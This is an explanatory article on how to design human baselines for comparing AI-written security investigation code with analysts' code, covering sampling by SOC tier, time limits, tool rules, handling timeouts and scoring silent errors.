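# Human baselines for AI-written code in security investigations

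## Code written during a security investigation, and three ways to compare it

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks that a researcher gives to an AI model. In security investigations, many of those tasks involve writing investigation code, meaning the queries, commands, parsers and short scripts that answer one question about one incident. Analysts usually write this code under time pressure and rarely review or reuse it. AI models now write this kind of code too. Whether that helps investigators depends on what one compares the model's code with, and at least three different comparisons have similar names.

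Much of this work is done by a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates alerts. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from a US not-for-profit research organisation, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Many SOCs also study particular attackers, manage vulnerabilities and hunt for intruders who have not triggered an alert. Most organisations generate more data than a SOC can process, so analysts spend a good part of the day searching and filtering it.

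The path from alert to response is fairly standard. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of AI adoption in security operations centers (SOCs), describes it based on incident-handling guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. Analysts first triage incoming events by discarding the noise and ranking the rest by severity. They then determine the scope and cause of the real incidents and document their findings. Containment and recovery follow, and new evidence can send the case back to analysis.

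SOCs commonly sort their analysts into three skill tiers. In the scheme that Casoria and colleagues adopt, L1 analysts have up to two years of experience and follow documented playbooks. L2 analysts have three to five years and do work that takes judgement, such as connecting evidence from several systems. L3 analysts have six years or more and handle the deep technical analysis. The tiers come from practitioner literature, vendor documentation and job descriptions, not a formal standard, so a study that reports "twelve L2 analysts" describes their experience and skills less precisely than it seems to.

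### Where an investigation calls for code

Established tools cover the common cases. Scanlon, Breitinger and colleagues (2023) explain in *ChatGPT for Digital Forensic Investigation* that investigators still write code because they often need a function that no current software offers, or need it quickly on a live system with few resources. Five kinds of code come up repeatedly.

| Kind of code | What it does | A question it might answer |
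|---|---|---|
| Log query | Searches collected records for matching events | Which accounts logged in from this address last week? |
| One-line command | Filters or reshapes a file on the spot | Which pages did this server take longest to deliver? |
| Parser | Turns the raw contents of a file into readable fields | Where did this drone fly? |
| Decoding script | Undoes the encoding that hides what malicious code does | What command did the attacker run? |
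| Detection rule | Describes a pattern so that tools can flag it when it appears | Is the same malware on any other server? |

The last two often go together. In the summer of 2025 attackers broke into servers running Microsoft's SharePoint software, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) analysed six of the files involved. Three were web shells, pages that an attacker plants on a web server to run commands through it. Attackers could also use the malware to run a command in PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, that profiled the server and sent data out. They had encoded the command in Base64, which turns any data into letters and digits, so an analyst has to decode it before reading it. CISA then published detection rules so that other organisations could look for the same files and behaviour.

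Detection rules don't fit the description of throwaway code well. An analyst is finished with a log query once it returns the answer, but a rule may keep raising alerts, or failing to raise them, long after people have forgotten the incident that prompted it.

### One case, from alert to conclusion

This case is invented, but its logging behaviour is real. A company in New York runs its public website on IIS, Microsoft's web server software. At 21:40 on a Tuesday in July, an alert fires because the web server has started PowerShell, which it normally has no reason to do. The L1 analyst on shift works through the playbook, rules out scheduled maintenance and passes the alert to an L2 analyst. The L2 analyst suspects that somebody uploaded a web shell through the site, and wants to know who sent files to the upload page in the twenty minutes before the alert. A ten-line script should be enough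 to find out. It opens Tuesday's web log, keeps the uploads between 21:20 and 21:40, and prints the addresses they came from.

It prints three addresses, all belonging to customers who were using the site at about 17:30 local time. Microsoft's *Log Files for a Web Site* states that IIS, in its default format, stamps every record in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). New York in July is four hours behind UTC, so the customers' visits are stamped at about 21:30, and the attacker's upload, at 21:31 local time, is stamped 01:31 on Wednesday.

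Suppose the analyst notices the error, corrects for the four hours, and reruns the script on the same file. It now prints nothing, because IIS by default also starts each daily log file at midnight UTC. At eight in the evening New York time, the server began writing to Wednesday's file, which the script never opened. The analyst could easily mistake the empty result for evidence that nobody uploaded anything, and conclude that the attacker got in some other way.

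A one-line query that Microsoft published for its Log Parser tool converts UTC to US Eastern time by subtracting a fixed five hours. This is correct for Eastern Standard Time but an hour off in July, when New York is on daylight saving time. A search with a twenty-minute window would then miss the upload. IIS also offers two other log formats that record local time, so a script that converts one server's times correctly may shift every event from another server.

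The correct script reads both days' files, converts the times and prints one address, which uploaded one file nine minutes before the alert. The analyst blocks that address, searches the other servers' logs for it and gives the file to an L3 colleague to decode.

Every wrong version above contains a silent error, meaning that the code runs without an error message but returns a wrong or incomplete answer. A crash would have delayed the analyst by a few minutes. The silent errors lead the team to investigate three innocent customers, or leave the attacker's entry point unexplained and still open. They are also hard to spot by reading the script, because the code does what its author intended. The mistake is an assumption about how the server keeps its logs, and a reviewer who shares that assumption will probably approve the code.

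### The drone parser

In the spring of 2026, Cyber Triage's public *DFIR + AI 2026 Challenge* invited practitioners to submit screenshots of generative AI doing well or badly in an investigation. (DFIR stands for digital forensics and incident response, and Cyber Triage is a commercial product in that field.) Cyber Triage's *DFIR+AI 2026 Challenge Winners* reports that one entrant gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, four files from a drone, and that Claude worked out a structure for the files and wrote a parser for them. Investigators use single-use code for this kind of job. NIST points out that drones come in many types, each with its own quirks. An analyst may well meet one that the usual tools cannot read.

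The parser ran but wrongly placed the drone over the Strait of Hormuz. Claude also mistakenly attributed other anomalies in the data to GPS jamming. Because one might expect GPS jamming in a contested waterway, each mistake made the other seem more plausible, and an analyst in a hurry could have accepted both.

It was exposed by ground truth, the known correct answer used to score a script's output. The files came from a collection that NIST hosts for testing and training. VTO Labs, a forensics firm in Colorado, bought 79 drones for the project and flew them in a controlled area with a set geographical boundary. NIST's *drone images* page lists a data sheet for each drone with the GPS limits of its flight and the day it flew. None of the flights were over the Strait of Hormuz. Investigators don't have such a sheet for a drone from a real case.

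The drone held more than 80 relevant files, but Claude had seen only four. When the challenge's organiser gave Claude the full data set, it got the answer right. This suggests that missing data caused the failure, although one rerun cannot rule out luck. If so, the failure was much like the skipped log file in New York, because in both cases the code treated part of the evidence as all of it.

Few of the other submissions allowed such a clear verdict, because the judges often could not tell whether the results in a screenshot were accurate, or how much of the work the AI had done and how much an older parsing tool had done for it. Ground truth has to come from a source other than the tools being tested. One team checked its AI's findings against a separate data file, but the same forensic product had supplied both, so the check would have missed any error in the product.

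Even with ground truth, we can't use the drone parser to compare AI with people, because nobody gave the same four files to an analyst, who might also have got them wrong.

### Three comparisons

Researchers can give the same tasks to a model working alone and a person working alone, then compare their scores. This tests whether the model could do the task in the person's place. It needs a human baseline in the strict sense, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the usual conditions: people should have the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the AI system. That paper proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits a test of general ability, but it would reveal little about SOC work, where the relevant people are analysts who already write queries. The choice of analysts affects the result, and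 so does the time limit. A time-pressed baseline comes from people working under a limit like the one an investigation imposes, while an unhurried baseline is human code written without one, often with review. Readers can't judge any baseline without knowing who the people were and what they had to work with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires developers to state both.

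A model can win this comparison without improving the work of analysts who use it. The analyst may miss the model's silent errors, or may spend all the time saved on checking its work. The model may also be strongest on tasks that the analyst already does well. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that tests of AI alone measure something different from tests of people and AI together, and that the field often treats only the former as worth measuring. They would keep standalone tests as a cheap screen and use real participants for systems close to deployment. This seems sensible for SOC tools, since testing every new model on working analysts would be slow and expensive.

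The direct way to measure how much an AI helps or hurts analysts' work is to compare analysts who have it with analysts who don't. An uplift trial is the experimental version of this comparison, in which the researcher randomly assigns who gets the AI. Random assignment matters because analysts who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled, or may work on easier cases. The word "uplift" suggests an improvement, but the measured effect can also be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a useful template for stating a result, and a claim about help that can't be stated this way probably goes beyond its evidence. For a SOC, the result would read something like this: among L2 analysts investigating web server intrusions, assignment to the AI assistant changed the share of correct conclusions by X percentage points,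 plus or minus Y, compared with their usual tools, over a four-week study.

The remaining comparison tests whether AI code matches code that people wrote earlier, such as a published detection rule or an open-source parser. The earlier code was usually written without hurry, perhaps over weeks and with reviewers and users to report bugs, so a model that falls short of it might still beat anything an analyst could write before the end of a shift. A model that matches it may have done so partly because the published code was in its training data. The comparison is most useful to someone considering replacing an established tool. Cyber Triage's *DFIR+AI Primer* advises against doing that for well-known file formats, because the new parser runs no faster than the old one and takes far more checking. It does recommend AI for new and unknown formats, where there may be no earlier code to compare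 with.

Real studies mix these comparisons. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can build AI agents, reports a human baseline from people who had a soft limit of four hours per task and permission to use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The baseline was therefore people with AI, so the comparison is closer to measuring what a person adds to a model than whether a model can match a person. That is a reasonable comparison if readers know the baseline included AI, but often they do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many thresholds for dangerous or expert-level AI capability do not specify whether the human baseline had AI assistance.

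### Better than a hurried analyst, or good enough to rely on

Suppose that analysts with fifteen minutes per case reach the right answer in four cases out of ten, and that a model reaches it in six. The model is clearly better than the hurried analysts, but a team that acted on its answers unchecked would still act on a wrong answer in four cases out of ten. The comparison also depends on the analysts and their time limit, so choosing less experienced people or a tighter limit can make the model come out ahead. Whether the model is good enough to rely on depends on the errors it still makes, how many of them somebody will catch, and how much harm the others do.

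The amount of checking an AI's work needs varies a great deal from case to case. SANS, a security training organisation, says on the page for its Find Evil! competition in autonomous investigation that "a fast answer you cannot trust is worse than a slow one". That is too strong for routine alerts, where a quick and mostly right answer may be enough. Cyber Triage ties the amount of checking to the stakes. A low-severity alert may need very little, but in a criminal case that could send someone to jail, a person should verify every item in the final result. It advises against using AI when the checking takes longer than the time the AI saved.

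The same script can be good enough for a minor alert but far from good enough for court, even though its comparison with a hurried analyst's work is the same in both cases. Investigators may also be able to rely on one tool more than another with the same error rate, if one tends to crash when it fails and the other returns plausible but wrong addresses. A hurried analyst is an odd baseline for a detection rule, because the rule keeps running after the deadline that excused its roughness has passed.

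## Choosing the people, the time limit and the tools for a human baseline

The claim that the baseline has to support should determine the people, the time limit and the tools. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly which ability they mean to measure before they develop or run anything. The guidance covers automated tests of models, but this advice applies equally to human baselines. The following three claims about investigation code call for quite different studies.

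| Claim | People | Time | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can take over routine log queries from L1 analysts | L1 analysts who already use those logs | What a shift allows, perhaps 15 minutes | Whatever they normally use |
| The model can write a parser for an unknown file format as well as a specialist | L3 analysts or forensic developers | Several hours, with freedom to stop | Whatever they normally use |
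| The model has overtaken human skill at writing queries | All three tiers, with separate results | Several limits | Documentation only |

Beating the human baseline in one row is weak evidence that a model would beat the baseline in another. A model that beats L1 analysts at fifteen-minute queries may still do much worse than a forensic developer who has an afternoon to work.

Many published baselines have more basic problems. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used measurement theory and the AI evaluation literature to write a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They turned it into a checklist and used it to review 115 baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. The paper's lay summary describes most of the comparisons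 as not very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, or gave people and AI systems effectively different tasks.

Researchers can easily give people and models different coding tasks by accident. If the model's prompt lists the field names in a log and the analyst has to discover them, the study partly measures the effect of having the documentation. The human sample can also be very small. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, cite a claim, based on a single human annotator, that an image classifier had surpassed people.

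Their advice and the reporting rules in *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggest a short checklist for investigation code:

- Did the analysts and the model get the same log files, the same description of the fields and the same question?
- Did the researchers run a small pilot to catch confusing instructions and technical faults?
- Did they keep their own team out of the sample, and vary the order of the tasks?
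- Does the write-up give the number of analysts, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and the time and resources they had?
- Does it show how much the analysts differed from one another, and list the remaining differences between the human and AI tests?

### Sampling and screening by tier

Skill tiers are a sensible way to divide a sample, and duties are a safer guide to a person's tier than job titles, which are unreliable. *SAIBERSOC* (2020), a method for testing SOCs with synthetic attacks, gives examples of these duties: Tier 1 analysts sort alerts, Tier 2 analysts plan the containment, and Tier 3 analysts develop tailored responses when an attack threatens critical operations. A researcher can ask candidates which of these duties they performed last month.

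Years of experience are easy to record but predict performance poorly. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review of the evidence, concludes that after the first several years individual differences probably matter more than differences in experience. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), Peitek, Mucke and colleagues gave 37 programmers an hour to work out what up to 32 short Java programs did, and counted correct answers per minute. The usual measures of experience did not correlate with that score. The programmers' own estimates of their ability correlated with it much more strongly, as did signs that they were eager to learn. But 27 of the 37 were students, and reading short Java programs is very different from searching authentication logs, so a SOC study should test its analysts rather than rely on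 self-ratings alone.

In *Designing and Evaluating Screening Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2021), Danilova and colleagues present screening questions that programmers can answer quickly but other people mostly can't. *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (Kaur, Amft and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the team tried them on people who advertised programming skill on Clickworker, a crowd-work platform, 42% did not meet the criteria. The most reliable questions also took the longest, but *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022) found that time limits can make screening quicker and keep it reliable.

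Researchers still use these questions. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026), a survey of open-source contributors, required correct answers to all of its screening questions, which included reading a code fragment and predicting what some pseudocode would return. It did not require open-source experience, because that would have excluded the newcomers it was meant to study.

Some L1 analysts rarely write code, so a coding test that screens them out produces a baseline that outperforms the real L1 workforce. The L1 screen only has to confirm that candidates do the job, for instance by showing them an alert and asking what they would check next. For L2 and L3, a ten-minute query task with a known answer seems reasonable, as long as it uses different data from the main study.

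Researchers should report results separately for each analyst tier, because a pooled score depends on how many analysts come from each tier. Suppose L1 analysts solve 30% of the tasks and L3 analysts solve 80%. A sample of eight L1 and two L3 analysts would score 40%, while a sample of two L1 and eight L3 analysts would score 70%. A model that solves 55% would beat the first sample and lose to the second, even though the analysts in each tier perform equally well in both.

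### Familiarity with the logs

Familiarity with a particular system can matter much more than general experience. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on real issues from an internal code repository at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the repository. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both earned full marks. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's fix earned a quarter of the marks. The contractors were not beginners, since METR's paid baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average.

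The comparison covers a handful of issues in one repository, so the exact ratio will not carry over to a SOC, but the mechanism very likely will. In the New York case, an analyst who searched that web server's logs every week would have known they were in UTC, while a better programmer from another company might have made every one of the mistakes.

A study should record how well each analyst knows the log schema (which fields exist and what they mean), the query language and the organisation. Knowing the organisation includes knowing what is normal there, such as which administrator runs odd-looking scripts on Sunday nights. The right level of familiarity depends on who would otherwise do the work. A company considering AI for its own security operations centre should test analysts who know its logs, while an incident-response firm that works on unfamiliar networks should test people who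 have never seen the data.

Preparation can narrow the gap, but researchers have to control it. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in AI research, paid each of its 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. They saw only a high-level summary of the problem. Preparation was less even in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Penetration testers attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One of the study's ten professionals did a lot of scouting before receiving the study's machine and finished first, but skill may explain that result just as well as preparation, and nobody can now separate their effects.

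### Recruitment, pay and numbers

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 706 people from six sources researchers use to find developers. They recommend the freelancing site Upwork for practical coding studies, and Amazon's crowd-work site, with a screening survey, when a study needs many people quickly. The survey relied on self-reports and covered developers, so the advice is only a starting point for SOC work. Lin and colleagues found their professionals through referrals, security communities and professional organisations. People who answer such calls are probably keener than their colleagues. Recruiting a whole shift through an employer avoids some of that bias, but analysts may hold back or refuse to take part if they think their manager will see their scores.

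Pay affects how people work as well as whether they take part. On most of its longer tasks, METR paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues found that this gave contractors a reason to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. METR paid for up to eight hours per task, but its baseliners' success rate fell to about 50% on tasks of around an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, partly because of the pay scheme. Lin and colleagues instead paid a flat $2,000 for a commitment of at least ten hours, which removes the reason to rush but gives no extra reward for persistence.

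For a SOC baseline, it would make sense to pay for the whole session, even if the analyst finishes early, and add a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus should not make guessing worthwhile, because an analyst who confidently names the wrong customer does more damage than one who admits to having found nothing certain. The write-up should describe the payment scheme. Of the 59 security studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, 21 did not mention payment.

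The number of people a study needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. If three of five analysts solve a task, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 15% to 95%, which rules out very little. A study needs about 97 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% success at the usual 5% significance level. Ten analysts who do ten tasks each produce 100 attempts, but these aren't independent, because a strong analyst will do well on most of their tasks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten professionals were too few for hypothesis tests with enough statistical power.

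Dividing the sample by tier makes this problem worse. A small study is probably better off recruiting mainly from the tier its claim is about and presenting any other results as descriptive. Giving each analyst more tasks measures those analysts more precisely, but the study needs more analysts to estimate how much people in the tier vary.

### Fixed limits, free stopping and several limits

METR used two timing rules. On HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks, it measured how long people took to reach a target score, though they could give up. On RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, it gave people eight hours and measured the highest score they could reach.

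A fixed time limit suits a question with a real deadline, such as what a team can learn before it has to decide whether to shut down a server. However, an arbitrary choice of limit can decide the result. Letting analysts choose when to stop shows how much checking they consider enough, which a fixed limit can hide. But it also measures their patience, and the fastest analyst may have skipped the checking.

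Researchers can learn more from several time limits than from one. If they randomly assign analysts to 10, 30 or 60 minutes, they can plot accuracy against time, and may find that a model beats analysts who have 10 minutes but loses to those who have 60. This requires more human attempts, and Kwa and colleagues judged it impractical to collect enough to draw such a curve for every task. A SOC study could instead draw one curve across a group of similar tasks.

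Asking the same analyst for an answer at regular intervals costs less than using different analysts for each time limit. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar plan for AI systems that investigate a ransomware attack. At each stage, for example every 30 minutes, the system has to give its current assessment and cite log entries that support it. Analysts could do the same. But somebody who knows they have an hour may spend the first ten minutes exploring, so their ten-minute answer will probably be worse than that of somebody with a ten-minute limit.

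Researchers also have to decide when to start the clock. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. An analyst on shift already knows how to file a finding, so for tasks this short, analysts should do a practice run first, and the clock should start when they see the case.

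### What to do with timeouts

In a hypothetical trial, five analysts attempt a task with a 60-minute limit. Three produce a correct answer, after 10, 20 and 40 minutes, and two time out. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 20 minutes, the cube root of 10 × 20 × 40. METR averages successful human times in this way. The median over all five analysts is 40 minutes, because two were faster and two timed out. A model that reliably needed 30 minutes would therefore seem slower than the analysts if the baseline were the geometric mean, but faster if it were the median.

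Leaving out the timeouts also makes people appear faster when the time limit is shortened, even though fewer of them solve the task. With a 30-minute limit, only the analysts who took 10 and 20 minutes would succeed, and the geometric mean would drop to about 14 minutes. The median would correctly become "more than 30 minutes".

Survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event, includes the attempts that timed out. Each is recorded as a right-censored time, meaning that the analyst needed longer than 60 minutes. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logic problems, treats runs that the researchers stopped early in the same way. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which goes through the finishing times in order. At each one, it multiplies the share still unsolved by (1 − d/n), where n is the number of people still working just before that time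 and d is the number who finish at that time.

| Minute | Still working (n) | Finish (d) | Estimated share still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| 60 | 2 | 0 | 40%, and unknown after this |

The share falls below half at 40 minutes, which is the median again. Because everybody stopped at the same limit, simple counting would have given the same answer. The method is more useful when people stop at different times. If a real alert calls one of the two unsuccessful analysts away at minute 30, counting her as a failure gives a success rate of 60%, and dropping her from the data gives 75%. The estimator counts her as still working until minute 30 and leaves her out afterwards. At minute 40 one of the two remaining analysts finishes, so the unsolved share falls from 60% to 30%, and the estimated success rate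 within the hour is 70%.

Treating an analyst as interrupted only works if the interruption had nothing to do with how the task was going. An analyst who gives up because she is stuck is less likely to solve the task than those who continue, so treating her as interrupted would make the group look better than it is. She should be counted with the people who had not solved the task by the limit. Wrong answers also need separate treatment, because an analyst who confidently submits one after ten minutes has not solved the task in ten minutes. No method can determine from these data whether the two analysts who timed out needed 61 minutes or six hours.

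### Which tools to allow

An unaided analyst, with documentation and an empty editor, is the right baseline for isolating human skill. For a SOC deciding whether to adopt a model, the realistic alternative is an analyst with today's usual tools. Both kinds of study may be reported only as the model beating "human experts", so readers could easily confuse the two.

Many analysts keep a personal library of old queries and adapt them, so banning these libraries turns the task partly into a memory test. Allowing them brings in code that the analyst may have written carefully months earlier, so the baseline no longer reflects only work done under time pressure. This is fine if the claim is about how analysts work in practice, since they normally use these libraries. The researchers should save a copy of what each analyst brought and note which tasks it helped with.

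Analysts also normally use web search, but it can reveal the answer if the case comes from a public training set. The International Network's guidance recommends disabling internet access where it is not essential, because models may look up benchmark answers. People can look them up too. Giving analysts and the model the same offline copy of the relevant documentation avoids most of the problem, but they lose access to forum posts, which often contain the useful answer.

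A test can't easily replace an analyst's colleagues. An L1 analyst who gets stuck can pass the case on, so testing analysts alone measures something narrower than what the SOC can do. Cai and colleagues chose today's SOC as the standard for their benchmark, and would give AI systems no more information about the attack than the human team had. The baseline for a claim about replacing a shift should be a whole shift, even though each team then counts as only one observation.

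The rule on AI assistants needs the most care. METR prohibited certain AI tools on HCAST, recorded screens and audio to catch cheating, and excluded attempts that broke the rule. RE-Bench participants could use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. *TasteVal* let its experts use the same AI coding model that the AI systems under test used, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This compromise suited its question because it kept differences in coding ability from obscuring differences in research judgement.

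For investigation code, that compromise would hide what the study is trying to measure. A better plan is to let most analysts use their normal tools, including an AI assistant if they have one at work, and to test a smaller group without AI. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, the difference between the groups gives a rough idea of what the assistant contributes.

### Equal conditions for a model

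A model's limits are hard to convert into a time limit for human analysts, because they can cover steps, attempts and the amount of text generated (counted in tokens, which are short pieces of words) as well as elapsed time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on simulated networks, allows 150 steps for breaking into a website and 500 for longer attacks through internal machines, with a two-hour timeout, and reports success within three attempts.

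Lin and colleagues compared people and AI agents over the same elapsed time. They gave both the same kind of virtual machine and scored only the first 10 of the 16 hours that their own agent, ARTEMIS, ran. But ARTEMIS could start sub-agents to follow several leads at once. It ran up to eight in parallel and averaged nearly three. One human participant, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server that others later reported, but never returned to it. Whether the parallel work is fair depends on the claim. A SOC waiting for an answer cares about elapsed time, and parallel work is part of what it would be paying for. A study of skill should hold total effort constant, or at least report it.

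Retries can distort a comparison even more. A model with a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in two attempts, and about a 78% chance in three. The same is true of a person. *TasteVal* uses the best of at least two expert attempts on each task as its human baseline. That is a demanding standard for research judgement, and probably too demanding for a SOC that assigns one analyst to a case.

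During an investigation, an extra attempt helps only if somebody can tell which attempt was right. A crash shows that the script needs another try, but a silent error gives no such sign, so a team with three scripts that print three different addresses still has to work out which, if any, is correct. The fairest rule is to let both the analyst and the model run their code, read error messages and revise as often as the limit allows, then score a single final answer from each. Repeated runs of the model are still useful for estimating how much its answers vary. The International Network advises running several and reporting the model's reasoning-effort setting, because more effort generally improves results and costs more. Testing the model at several budgets would also match a human study with several time limits.

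People and an AI can have unequal access to evidence even when they use the same machine. In the penetration test, ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious weakness that 80% of the people found through one. On an older server, the people gave up because modern browsers would not load its page, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line. Researchers need not remove every such difference, since some will also exist in a SOC. Cai and colleagues would score only outcomes, however much an AI's methods differ from a person's. That is sensible if both had a fair chance to obtain the evidence.

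### Laboratory time and incident time

A countdown creates time pressure, but a real incident also brings interruptions, fatigue and consequences. Very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, and their environments mostly change only when the participant acts. During an intrusion, the attacker may be deleting logs while the analyst writes a query. Lin and colleagues used a live university network of about 8,000 machines, which is unusually realistic, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

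Fatigue is partly a design choice. Cowley and colleagues suggest removing unnecessary fatigue when it isn't being studied, and keeping it when the question is whether a machine does better at tiring work. Handling alerts on a night shift seems tiring, so testing a rested volunteer on a weekday morning could overstate human performance, although an unfamiliar keyboard, a strange log viewer and knowing that nothing is at stake could lead the test to understate it. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

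Researchers can reproduce some of these conditions in the laboratory by running half the sessions at the end of a shift, or by interrupting analysts with a second alert at a random moment without stopping the clock. A workload questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, which Cowley and colleagues recommend, would measure how demanding participants found the task. The stakes are harder to reproduce, because a bonus doesn't create the same pressure as the risk of leaving a hospital's network open to an attacker. If the SOC keeps timestamps in its case records, researchers can compare the laboratory times with those of similar real cases, after subtracting the hours spent waiting for someone to approve a search.

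## Counting errors in hurried code and the time needed to check it

Researchers can't tell whether people's answers were right by counting how many finished within a time limit. They have to score every attempt, using the same method for people and models. Nearly every attempt at writing investigation code has one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | How it might look in the New York case | What the team knows afterwards |
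|---|---|---|
| No submission | The analyst is still writing when time runs out | It has no answer |
| Crash | The script stops at a damaged line in the log | It has no answer, and usually an error message |
| Visible error | The script prints uploads dated 1970 | Something is wrong |
| Silent error | The script prints three customers' addresses | It has what looks like an answer |
| Correct answer | The script prints the attacker's address | It has what looks like an answer |

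The team can't tell the last two apart without ground truth. Since only the final submission counts, a script that crashes twice and then works is a correct answer that took longer. An answer that the logs don't contain enough evidence is correct if the evidence is missing, and otherwise counts as a non-submission. Some people will notice an error that others miss, so the researchers need a rule for what counts as visible before they start. For example, they could show the output to a colleague who doesn't know the answer and allow two minutes to object.

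Merging the categories can greatly change a result. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had three small commercial models write 450 Python scripts for construction-safety calculations. About 85% of the scripts ran, but about 45% of those silently gave wrong results. Counting only crashes as failures would have given a success rate of about 85% instead of about 47%. These figures are weak evidence about investigation code because the models are old, an AI judge did much of the scoring, and the models had instructions to fill in realistic values for anything the user had left out, which makes this kind of error more likely.

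Partial credit also hides silent errors. Casterella and Vijayasarathy (2013), in *An Experimental Investigation of Complexity in Database Query Formulation Tasks*, asked 33 students to write queries in SQL, the standard database language, and first graded them by the share of correct elements. One query scored 85% although it lacked most of the operators that combine its conditions and the function that extracts the year. When the researchers instead marked each query right or wrong, they found that vague wording did more harm on harder tasks, an effect they had not found with the partial scores. Allen and Parsons (2006), in *A Little Help can Be A Bad Thing*, also scored only the result, because typing ">" instead of "<" is a one-character slip that can return exactly the wrong records.

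### Hidden evidence and planted edge cases

Analysts normally test a script on the log they are investigating. If researchers score it on that same log, they will miss any mistake that doesn't affect its output there. For instance, the fixed five-hour conversion from the New York case would pass on a January log.

The remedy is to give the analyst and the model a sample log to work with, then run the submitted script, unchanged, on hidden logs that contain events the researchers planted. Some of those events should be edge cases, meaning unusual but legitimate inputs that break a careless assumption. For the web server, they might include:

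- an upload at 20:10 New York time in July, which IIS writes to the next day's file;
- an upload in January and another in July, on either side of the clock change;
- a second server that records local time;
- a damaged line just before the attacker's upload, where a script may stop or skip too much;
- a log with no uploads at all, for which the correct output is empty.

If each edge case has its own hidden log, researchers can see which assumption failed. The cases must also be fair. If an expert with plenty of time and the documentation can't anticipate one, either it is a trick question or the researchers have the ground truth wrong.

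Failing on a hidden log from another season may not matter for a throwaway query, but it matters a great deal for a detection rule or parser that colleagues will reuse. Researchers should therefore report separate scores for the answer to the case and for the hidden logs.

### Missed evidence, false leads and damage

Suppose a hidden log contains eight malicious uploads. Script A returns six of them and nothing else. Script B returns all eight, along with 40 uploads by ordinary customers. Script A has a recall of 75% (the share of the real events it found) and a precision of 100% (the share of its results that were real). Script B has a recall of 100% and a precision of 17%. B is more useful to an analyst who is still working out how far an intrusion spread and can check 48 results, but it is unsuitable for blocking addresses automatically because it would also block ordinary customers.

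Missed evidence is usually harder to discover than a false lead, which gives somebody a reason to look again. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) reviews research on human error and notes that people rarely detect omissions, especially those that come from misreading the situation. In one experiment he cites, 44% of spreadsheets had errors when the researchers did not count omissions, and 63% when they did. The script that listed three innocent customers in New York made both kinds of mistake, but the one that printed nothing was probably more dangerous, even though it only missed evidence.

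All of this assumes code that only reads data. An analyst can correct a bad query and run it again on the same data, but if a script deletes files, disables accounts or writes to the disk under investigation, the original state may be impossible to recover. Crashes are also more serious, because a script that should disable ten accounts but fails after the fourth leaves the system in a state nobody planned.

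Researchers should run such scripts on disposable copies. They can take a hash of the evidence (a fingerprint that changes if the data does) before and after the run, and list every file, account and process that changed. They should report unauthorised changes in a separate column of the results. Altering evidence is a serious failure even when the answer is correct, and averaging it into an accuracy score would hide it.

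### How often people get short code wrong

The best long-running evidence on quick, unreviewed code comes from spreadsheets. People write them to answer business questions, often without training as programmers, and a wrong formula usually produces a plausible number. Panko reports that people make mistakes in about 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial actions, such as writing a program statement. In four large collections of industrial code inspections, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines had errors. Across 14 laboratory studies with 967 people, 3.9% of spreadsheet cells had errors.

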